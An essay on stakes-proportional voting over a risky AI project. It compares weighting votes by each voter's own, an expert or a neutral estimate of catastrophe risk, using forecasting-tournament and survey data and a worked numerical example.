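# Whose risk estimates should set people's influence over AI when they disagree about catastrophe

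## Why a person's stakes depend on an estimate of risk

The familiar rule for collective decisions gives every adult citizen of a country one vote of equal weight. Some philosophers and economists argue instead that the people whose lives a decision will change should have a say in it, and that those whose lives it will change more should have more say. Applying this rule requires working out how much each person stands to gain or lose, which is difficult even when everyone knows what the decision will lead to. When nobody knows, it also requires estimating how likely each consequence is, and people may disagree about that. The disagreement is especially wide for decisions about advanced artificial intelligence, where estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from almost zero to almost certain. Whoever chooses the estimate therefore partly decides how much influence each person gets.

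### Votes in proportion to stakes

The older and simpler idea is the all-affected principle, which says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Its modern form is usually associated with the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but worried about where it led. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people in his country should vote in United States elections because of how those elections affected them. Fung and Gray illustrate the principle with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some regions a milder climate and others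 worse storms. Under the principle, people in all these regions should have a say, not just Texans.

This settles who gets a say but not how much. One could give an equal vote to everyone the decision affects beyond some threshold. Fung and Gray find it more natural, though harder to put into practice, to let influence grow with the size of the effect. This is the proportionality principle. Later writers keep returning to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's statement of it in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), that power in any decision should be proportional to individual stakes. A person's stake, in their sense, is how much better or worse her life would go under one option than under another, and not only financially.

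The principle is less radical than it sounds. It gives people equal votes when their stakes are roughly equal, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it is reasonable to describe stakes in general elections that way. It gives no vote to someone with no stake, which is roughly why residents of one town don't vote on parking in another. It also fits the idea that nobody else should vote on what a person may think or where she must live.

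In an example from Berndt Rasmussen's doctoral thesis on this way of voting, *Democracy and the Common Good* (2013), Abby, Beth and Charlie are deciding whether to eat out or cook at home. Abby and Beth would be slightly better off at a restaurant. Charlie is nearly broke and could not afford enough to eat there. With one vote each, they go out and Charlie stays hungry. If Charlie has three times as much at stake as either of the others, and so gets three votes, they stay in by three votes to two.

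Brighouse and Fleurbaey sketch three arguments for the principle that people with more at stake should have more power. The first concerns respect. Theorists commonly infer equal votes from equal respect, but the inference seems plausible only when stakes are similar. When stakes are blatantly unequal, an equal vote lets people with little at stake overrule people with a great deal at stake, which doesn't seem to respect them. The second concerns autonomy. Most people agree that a person should decide alone on matters that concern only her, and the principle extends this idea to shared decisions. The third is that the principle produces better results, which they support with a theorem.

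Take a choice between two options, x and y. Give each voter a weight, meaning the amount her vote counts, equal to the size of the difference between x and y for her. Suppose everyone votes for the option that is better for her. Then the winning option is the one under which people are better off in total. The proof is short. Write u(x) for how well off a given voter is under x. The weight behind x is the sum of u(x) − u(y) over everybody who does better under x. The weight behind y is the sum of u(y) − u(x) over everybody who does better under y. If x has more weight behind it, the gains from choosing x add up to more than the losses, and that is just another way of putting the claim that the total of u(x) across all voters exceeds the total of u(y). (Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general version, in which improvements for the badly off can count for more. The same reasoning goes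 through.)

*Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) uses invented numbers to illustrate a real dispute over taller buildings in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One resident in ten rents and might lose her home, and new housing is worth 100 units to her. The other nine own their homes and would each be 1 unit better off without it. In an ordinary referendum, the owners win by 90 per cent to 10. If votes are weighted by these amounts, every hundred residents cast 1,000 votes in favour and 90 against.

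Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a stake gives the size of a person's interest but not its direction, so someone who knew everyone's stakes would still need a vote to find the best option. A planner may know that a new road matters a lot to the people living beside it without knowing whether they would welcome it. Berndt Rasmussen explains that the planner must measure how big the difference between the options is for each person and compare it across people, but the voters supply the information about which option is better for whom. This division of labour becomes a problem when people disagree about the risk.

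Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, support proportional votes but argue that a person's weight should depend only on how much the decision affects her interests. They imagine three people facing three decisions, each of which matters immensely to a different person and hardly at all to the other two. With equal votes, all three can lose on the decision they care about most, whereas weighted votes let each of them win it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey tie the measurement of stakes to a theory of social justice, so that the worst-off can count for more. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about what justice requires, and that building one answer into the weights prevents voters from deciding the question themselves.

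### Where a probability comes in

In the examples so far, the consequences are known. Charlie will go hungry at the restaurant, and new housing will help the renters. When the consequences are uncertain, a person's stake has to be an expected value, which is the sum of what she would gain or lose in each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome. Suppose a project would bring her a gain G if it goes well and a loss L if it ends in catastrophe, and catastrophe has probability p. Her stake in whether it goes ahead is then the absolute value of (1 − p)G − pL. G and L are facts about her life, but p is a claim about the project, and she may not be a good judge of it. Her stake can't be calculated until somebody estimates p.

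The literature on weighted votes mostly does not discuss how a person's stakes depend on an estimate of risk. Angell and Huseby write that to set a person's weight, one needs to know how many of her interests the decision affects, how important they are to her, and how far the decision affects them. They do not include a probability. They note that versions of the all-affected principle differ over whether a person's interests must be actually, probably or possibly affected, but they do not say which version is right.

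Proportional weights depend on whether actual, possible or probable effects count. If only actual effects count, nobody can calculate the weights until the catastrophe has or has not happened, which is too late for a vote. Possible effects are easier to establish. Fung and Gray report that the political theorist Robert Goodin would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them. The critique *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading of the principle, but that it makes the principle unfit for its original purpose of drawing the boundaries of a decision-making group. Even if possible effects can determine who gets a vote, they cannot determine its weight, because a one-in-a-billion chance of death and an even chance are both possible. The weights must therefore depend on probable effects,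 which require a numerical estimate of risk.

According to Berndt Rasmussen, Fleurbaey showed in an unpublished paper that when the exact stakes are uncertain, voting weights in proportion to expected stakes will pick the option that is best in expectation. This leaves open whose expectation to use. Berndt Rasmussen has a "social planner", which could be a person, an institution or a computer, assess the stakes, but she concedes that this only moves the problem. People will disagree about how to define stakes, and if they vote on the definition, that vote needs weights too. She is concerned with rival theories of well-being, but the regress looks just as bad for rival probabilities. In practice, she suggests, a planner could use proxies such as where people live and what work they do, or social research on how policies affect different groups. This might work tolerably well for a congestion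 charge, one of her examples, but it is hard to see what proxy could be used for a person's chance of dying in a kind of catastrophe that has never occurred.

Rough estimates of people's stakes would be good enough if they disagreed only modestly about the risk. Flanigan and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss of welfare grows only in proportion to the error in the stakes, so even order-of-magnitude estimates can help a lot. In their housing example, the renters would still win, by 100 to 90, if their stakes were understated tenfold. But because the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error, it offers little protection when one side's estimate of the risk is a thousand times the other's.

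They also consider what to do when nothing is known about voters' stakes. Each voter gets a fixed amount of voting power to divide among several issues, and how she divides it shows what matters to her. She doesn't have to state a probability, but if she thinks catastrophe is likely, she will presumably put more of her voting power toward preventing it. Her own estimate therefore in effect sets her weight on that issue, up to her fixed total.

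### Weighing a vote and casting it

A vote of this kind can involve two probability estimates. The voter uses one to decide which option to support. Whoever runs the vote uses the other, called the weighting estimate, to calculate how much her vote counts. The two may be the same number.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey are fairly clear about how people may cast their votes. Voters may have wrong beliefs about what a policy will do, and good public deliberation can help correct them. When people's beliefs conflict but are all reasonably informed, there is nothing objectionable, "or so it seems", in letting them vote on those beliefs. Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not discuss which beliefs should determine how much each person's vote counts, and their other remarks do not settle it.

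One of those remarks is that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to earn a person more power. I don't think this rules out letting a worried person's own estimate of risk raise her weight.

A high estimate of risk is a belief rather than a feeling, since a person can calmly put the risk at one in two, or be terrified while knowing that it is tiny. Still, the remark suggests that stakes should be something other people can check. However, Brighouse and Fleurbaey also observe that in many theories of justice a person's interests depend substantially on her own view of what is best for her, though this point is about values and does not obviously apply to probabilities.

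Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, arguing that knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. They think experts should gain influence by persuading voters. Calculating everyone's weight from an expert estimate of the risk gives experts no extra votes, so the objection does not strictly apply. But it does let experts influence the result without persuading voters, which seems close to what Brighouse and Fleurbaey wanted to avoid. One could also extend Angell and Huseby's complaint about justice to risk, since basing weights on one side's estimate of a disputed risk settles part of the dispute before anyone votes. A defender of expert estimates would probably answer that evidence bears on a probability in a way it does not bear on a conception of justice.

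The theorem works because each voter's weight equals the gain she is voting for. Suppose the experts think the danger is slight and calculate that a certain woman has a great deal to gain from the project, so her vote gets a large weight. She thinks the danger is grave and votes against the project. A weight that measured her benefit from going ahead now counts towards stopping, and if the experts are right, the more she had to gain, the more damage her vote does. Using her own estimate for both her weight and her vote makes the two match again, but the winning option then maximises a sum of gains calculated from probabilities that cannot all be correct. The theorem holds in full only if the voters and the planner share one probability, which means they do not disagree about the risk.

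Berndt Rasmussen recounts that Fleurbaey considered the problem of voters who are mistaken about their own interests. One idea was to multiply each person's stake by an index of her reliability, so that someone who was always wrong would have a negative weight. Fleurbaey dismissed this as having no practical interest, because a voter who knew her weight was negative could easily manipulate the vote by voting the other way.

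### Is extinction an equal stake?

The worst catastrophes might seem to give everyone equal stakes. Sulphur over Texas would help some people and harm others, but human extinction would kill everybody. If everyone has the same thing to lose, the proportionality principle leads back to one person, one vote.

The losses differ slightly, since a twenty-year-old would lose more years than an eighty-year-old. The philosopher Axel Gosseries has examined the general case for giving older people's votes less weight. In the preface to *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, which contains his paper, Bowman (2022) reports that Gosseries finds the main arguments somewhat plausible at first but open to serious and perhaps insurmountable objections. So age may not be much of a reason to depart from equal votes.

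A shared interest in survival might even be a reason to give experts more power. In a footnote, Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow that it may be acceptable to give better-informed voters more power when all voters have the same interests and differ only in what they know. A vote purely about avoiding extinction looks like such a case. But real decisions about a risky technology are rarely only about extinction, because people also differ in what they would gain from the technology. A patient waiting for a cure could gain more than somebody in good health. Once interests diverge, Brighouse and Fleurbaey want informed people to have extra influence through deliberation rather than through greater voting power.

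People who would lose the same amount can still have different stakes, because the loss has to be multiplied by its probability. For example, two friends of the same age and health might stand to gain equally from a project if it goes well, but one thinks it is almost certain to end in extinction and the other thinks that is almost impossible. By their own estimates, the worried friend expects to lose nearly all her remaining life, while the other expects to lose almost nothing and to enjoy nearly all of the gain. If any single estimate is used for both, their stakes are the same. Whether extinction gives people equal stakes therefore depends on whose probability is used.

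The three main candidate rules differ only in which estimate of the probability of catastrophe sets the weight of each person's vote. Under all three, each person is free to vote based on whatever probability she believes. The own-estimate rule sets each person's weight using the probability she herself believes. The expert-estimate rule uses the probability given by a body of experts for everyone. The neutral-estimate rule uses, for everyone, a figure or range that does not side with any group's belief.

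## How far apart estimates of AI extinction risk are

The choice between the three rules matters a great deal for AI because people's estimates of the risk differ so widely. When researchers collected estimates in 2022, the typical AI expert thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the typical superforecaster did, and individuals within each group differed by far more.

Estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. Extinction means everybody dies, or nearly everybody. Catastrophe usually means that a large share of humanity dies, often a tenth, but most people survive. Disempowerment means that people live on but permanently lose control of their future, perhaps to AI systems. Someone could consistently put extinction at 1 per cent and disempowerment at 30 per cent. The popular shorthand "P(doom)", a person's probability that AI will end in disaster,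 can refer to any of these outcomes, so a P(doom) figure means little unless one knows which outcome the person meant.

### The 2022 tournament

For some years the best-known figures came from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which tabulated his own estimates of the risks to humanity. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, an economist, recalls that he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of many people's estimates, found none, and decided to run one themselves. They spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction.

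Karger and Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change or long-run risks in general.

Participants first made forecasts alone. As Clancy explains in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts, and forecast again. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the two sides debated and revised their forecasts again. There were 59 questions, and people typically spent dozens of hours on them.

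Paying people for accuracy works badly when the answer won't be known until 2100, so for questions about years after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, scoring higher the closer those predictions were. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make more accurate short-range forecasts. It is unknown whether this also applies to forecasts about the end of the century.

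These were the median forecasts for AI. Extinction here means fewer than 5,000 people remain, and catastrophe means more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
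| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The two groups disagree most, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts' figure for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', while their figure for 2100 is about eight times as high. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates as a sample of the public. Their median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent, closer to the experts' figure than to the superforecasters'.

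The median estimates of the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 were 6 per cent among experts, 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, measured in percentage points, and least about nuclear war.

People who gave low forecasts could still think the problem important. Hadshar reports that the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid the various risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI one. They may have thought efforts to avoid AI risk were underfunded relative to the risk.

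All these figures date from 2022. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Disagreement inside each group

Medians hide most of the disagreement. Among the superforecasters who gave a number above zero for AI extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. The AI experts disagreed less. Apart from two outliers, their estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, still almost a thousandfold range. For extinction by 2030, however, the AI experts' highest estimate was roughly ten billion times their lowest.

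Extreme answers account for some of this spread. Seven people, most of them superforecasters, put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* leaves out such zeros and calculates the annual risk at the fifth percentile, the level that only one in twenty of the remaining forecasters went below. That annual risk amounts to roughly one in a million over the whole period to 2100. At the other end, one in twenty gave 37 per cent or more. With the zeros and the most extreme tenth of the other answers removed, the top of the range is still several hundred thousand times the bottom.

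*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, despite rewards for sharing their best arguments. Perfectly rational people examining the same evidence should have converged somewhat. Karger and colleagues find the result less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and had little fear of embarrassment because nobody would check their long-range forecasts for decades. The most worried participants fit this account, since their long-range forecasts were particularly extreme but their short-range ones were not, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

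Practical problems may also help explain why few participants changed their minds. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, some participants describe running out of energy before the two sides met. One recalls that his teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted to arrange calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. A better-designed debate might have changed more minds, although a smaller, more intensive one in 2023 changed few.

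### Which group has the better record?

If one group had clearly been more accurate, there would be a case for using its members' risk estimate to weight people's influence. The tournament provides two kinds of evidence about which group is more accurate, and neither is strong.

The first comes from the reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted what others would say. Superforecasters scored better than experts, and in both groups, those who scored well gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar reports that the best-scoring fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 per cent for all AI experts. But that fifth was only five people. The superforecasters' lead also came from predicting one another, since the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time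 discussing forecasts together, so they may just know each other's views.

The second kind of evidence is better because it compares forecasts with events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checks the 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts whose outcomes were known by 2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

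Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in neither group beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend. More importantly, the institute found almost no correlation between how accurate a person had been and how likely they thought extinction was. The full set of results therefore doesn't show that the experts are nearer the truth about extinction.

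Sceptics who were surprised by the speed of AI progress should perhaps raise their estimates somewhat, since several of the sceptical arguments in the tournament relied on slow progress. But someone who expected AI to do mathematics by 2025 may still be wrong about whether it will kill everybody.

### How the wording changes the answer

The tournament report also describes an experiment on the public that casts doubt on whether some of these numbers measure a settled belief. In the original survey, the college graduates gave their answers as percentages. In a follow-up, the organisers first showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to fill in the missing number in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction by 2100.

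When only the questionnaire was changed, the median estimate for extinction from all causes fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold drop. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which mattered more. People tend to see percentages in settings like elections, where the likely answers run from about 5 to 95, and odds in settings like lotteries. Somebody who wants to express "possible but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 1 per cent in one format and one in a million in the other. Or the examples might have had the larger effect, by reminding people how small a probability can be. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by giving tiny examples as percentages and large ones as odds.

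A public survey seems a poor way to measure stakes because, under the own-estimate rule, whoever worded the question could change people's weights enormously without changing their beliefs about the risk.

The experiment did not include experts or superforecasters, so it is less clear how much this affects them. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that they would be less susceptible, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but a much smaller effect could still be large. If a change of wording lowered the experts' estimate by a factor of a hundred, it would fall from 3 per cent to 0.03 per cent, well below the superforecasters' original figure. The participants could also have anchored on the background material on AI, which listed seven earlier forecasts, four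 of them exactly 5 per cent.

### Newer figures

Since 2022 several groups have asked new people about AI risk, but they have rarely asked the same question. The closest to an update of the tournament is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about catastrophe as the tournament defined it: the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's report on that survey, gives no figure for extinction. The institute also asked panelists to suppose that AI progress up to 2030 would be either slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, or rapid, producing AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

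The panel's median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1 per cent and 10 per cent if it is rapid. The tournament's AI experts had estimated 12 per cent by 2100 without assuming any particular speed of progress. The panel is a different group of people, so its lower estimates are not evidence that experts have become less worried.

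The panel also estimated the chance that AI will cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave the highest median estimate, 70 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for experts and 35 per cent for the general public. Superforecasters therefore think AI is likely to cause serious harm, but doubt that it will kill a large part of humanity.

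The word "catastrophic" can also mean something far milder than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. For 18 of the 24 risks, they estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no further precautions. They put the chance at 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design.

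Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The panel's threshold was much higher, at a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The same expert could therefore give both that more alarming-sounding estimate and the panel's 1 per cent for 2030 without contradicting herself.

The highest estimates come from people who work on the problem. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked people due to attend for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent, and their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Disempowerment accounts for a good part of these estimates. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but thought there was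 a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Respondents also disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One would not include a future in which humanity deliberately handed over to AI successors that shared many of its values.

The survey's respondents lead organisations that exist because their founders thought the risk was high. People who think the risk is negligible seldom make a career of preventing it, and would not have been at the summit. A critic of the survey added that the organisers had invited people partly from one school of thought, leaving others underrepresented. The figure fairly describes what that community believes, but using it as evidence that the community is right would be circular.

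Surveys of AI researchers at large partly avoid this problem. In the autumn of 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 per cent, but the mean was about 16 per cent because a minority gave very large numbers. A body that wanted to set everyone's weight by "what AI researchers think" would therefore have to choose between two figures that differ by a factor of three, with no basis in the data for preferring either. Response rates are another difficulty, since only about one in six of those invited replied to the previous year's edition. If worried researchers are more likely to answer, both figures are too high.

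The tournament's experts were also a selected group. The organisers recruited them through organisations that work on existential risk, university departments, laboratories, blogs and Twitter. About 42 per cent of the experts, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and a commenter on the announcement suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

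Confirmed sceptics' estimates are the hardest to collect, because many sceptics refuse to give a number, and some think nobody should base policy on such numbers. The philosopher David Thorstad did give one in 2021, putting the risk by 2070 at 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million. Readers on a forum where many people worry about AI were incredulous, but his estimate would not have placed him among the most sceptical tenth of the tournament's superforecasters.

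The public's estimates depend on the survey. In an earlier poll, the research group Rethink Priorities asked American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 and estimated a median of 15 per cent, whereas the college graduates in the tournament had said 2 per cent. Other polls ask how concerned people are, or whether extinction is "somewhat likely", and such answers can't be converted into a probability. A person may reasonably be very concerned about a 1 per cent risk of everybody dying. The panel's 2026 survey did ask the public for a probability, but the resulting 35 per cent was for the smaller disaster.

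### Why forecasters disagree

One simple explanation is that some people know the arguments better than others. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many, though highly skilled in machine learning, had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety, the study of how to keep AI from causing harm. The experts least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

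Field takes this to mean that the gap in knowledge influences how people assess the risk. That may be so, but the influence could also run the other way, since people who find the subject far-fetched have little reason to read about it. A better test is to make sure people who disagree understand one another, then see whether they still disagree.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts recommended by the project's funder and others in the effective altruism community. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Over eight weeks, both groups read, argued online and held video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned experts 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined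 as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The concerned group's estimate fell from 25 per cent to 20, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 per cent to 0.12. Of the six people in the concerned group who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had given AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so even that small drop was partly due to outside events. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the arguments does not seem to explain much of the gap, at least between these two groups.

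Different expectations about the near future seem to explain little of the disagreement. The participants searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their estimates as much as possible. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This is partly because the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1 per cent chance. If it did happen, their own estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but would still be far below the other side's.

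Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. As Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous.

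The tournament's follow-up survey shows a similar pattern. Hadshar reports that, among respondents, AI experts had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about nine times the superforecasters' figure. When both groups were asked about extinction by 2200, assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, the experts said 7 per cent and the superforecasters 3 per cent.

Timing cannot fully explain the gap, though, because both sides of the 2023 project expected very capable AI this century and still differed more than a hundredfold on the risk it posed by 2100. The sceptics thought that killing every human would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and were more confident that society would respond to the danger. They also started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the view that the arrival of a more intelligent species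 has often been bad for others, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is and has little to do with AI.

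Evidence about AI will not easily settle this kind of disagreement. One of the most informative questions for both groups in 2023 was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mainly because a change of mind among people they trust would suggest that something surprising had been discovered, though deference to friends might also play a part. Most of the project's other questions also resolve in 2030. The institute leaves open how far a group that turns out to be right about AI in 2030 should be trusted about 2100. A society that has to decide about AI before 2030 will have to choose among estimates that argument and experience have not brought much closer together.

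## One vote on an AI project, counted under each rule

To compare the rules, suppose a community votes on whether a large AI project goes ahead or halts. If the project ends in catastrophe, each person loses L = 100 units of well-being, which stands for everything she has left. If it succeeds, she gains a benefit B (called G earlier). If it halts, she gains and loses nothing. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at p expects (1 − p)B − pL from going ahead. She votes to go ahead if that number is positive and to halt if it is negative. Her vote's weight is the absolute value of the same formula, but calculated with the weighting estimate of p, which may not be her own.

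To start with, B is 5 for everybody, so success is worth a twentieth of what catastrophe would take away. The numbers are illustrative, but 5 is not an absurd choice. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models a planner who can adopt an AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, at a one-off risk of killing everyone. The risk the planner should accept depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. It is 35 per cent if the value falls slowly, 4.9 per cent on a middle assumption and 1.9 per cent if it falls quickly. With L at 100, these risks correspond to values of B of about 54, 5 and 2.

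### Each voter's own estimate

Everyone in a community of 100 stands to gain 5 if an AI project goes well and lose 100 if it ends in catastrophe. A concerned voter puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent. Her expected gain is 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 100 = −21.25, so under the own-estimate rule she casts 21.25 votes to halt the project. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent expects to gain 0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 100, or about 4.9, and casts that many votes to go ahead. Their voting weights differ only because their risk estimates do. If 19 people are concerned and 81 are sceptics, the concerned voters have about 404 votes and the sceptics about 396, so the project halts. With one vote each, the concerned side would need 51 people to halt it.

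Equal voting can sometimes approximate weighted voting without anyone calculating weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that a minority with a lot at stake can win an ordinary ballot if enough of a mildly interested majority don't vote. Here, at least 63 of the 81 sceptics would have to abstain.

*The price of ‘one person, one vote’* (Azrieli, 2018) measures the harm done by equal votes as the welfare a group loses when its voting rule has to treat everyone alike. In the invented vote, that loss depends on whose probability one uses. If we use each person's own probability and add up what all 100 expect, equal votes lose the group about 7 units by letting the project go ahead. If the sceptics are right, going ahead would gain the community 490 units, which the weighted vote gives up by rejecting the project. If the concerned voters are right, going ahead would lose it 2,125 units.

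### The mean belief and the median belief

The 19 per cent threshold is an instance of a general result. A voter's expected gain can be rewritten as B − p(B + L). Because she votes for whichever option she expects to be better, and her weight is the size of the difference, her votes add exactly this amount to the total in favour (or subtract it, if the amount is negative). Over n voters with the same B and L, the total is nB − (B + L) × (the sum of everybody's p). Dividing by n shows that the project goes ahead if

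mean p < B / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, here 5/105 or 4.8 per cent. With one vote each, the project goes ahead if more than half the voters put p below this, meaning that the median p is below it. So the own-estimate rule compares the mean p with the break-even probability, while equal voting uses the median.

The mean responds strongly to high estimates and hardly at all to differences among low ones. If 19 people are sure the project is safe and a twentieth is sure it is fatal, the mean is 5 per cent and the project halts, by 100 votes to 95. But a sceptic who says one in a thousand has a weight of 4.9, almost the same as the 5 she would have if she said one in a billion. The vast spread among the superforecasters' low estimates would therefore barely affect the count.

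Real risk estimates are skewed enough for the choice of rule to change the result. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean of about 16 per cent. If success were worth 10 rather than 5, the break-even probability would be 9.1 per cent, and the same researchers would go ahead under equal votes but halt under the own-estimate rule. Which result is better depends on why some estimates are so high. The people who gave them may have seen something the rest missed, in which case the median is a poor guide because it doesn't reflect how high their estimates are. But if the high estimates are mistakes, the largest mistakes have the most influence on the mean.

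When people differ in what they have to gain and lose, the mean weights each person's belief by her B + L. B + L is the difference between her best and worst outcomes if the project goes ahead, so it measures how much she has at stake in whether the catastrophe happens. The project goes ahead if the weighted mean is below the sum of everyone's B divided by the sum of everyone's B + L.

Gollier (2006), in *Whom should we believe?*, reached a similar conclusion by asking a different question: what probabilities should a group use when its members disagree but can share risks efficiently, as they can with insurance and financial markets? Suppose one member bears a fifth of the group's risk. If she thinks one outcome is 1 per cent more likely than another, and everyone else thinks the two are equally likely, the group should treat the first as 0.2 per cent more likely. If the others have fully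 insured a member, her beliefs should not count at all. Similarly, a person who would be equally well off whether the AI project succeeded or failed has a B + L of zero. She may still have a vote, but her opinion of the risk does not affect how much it counts.

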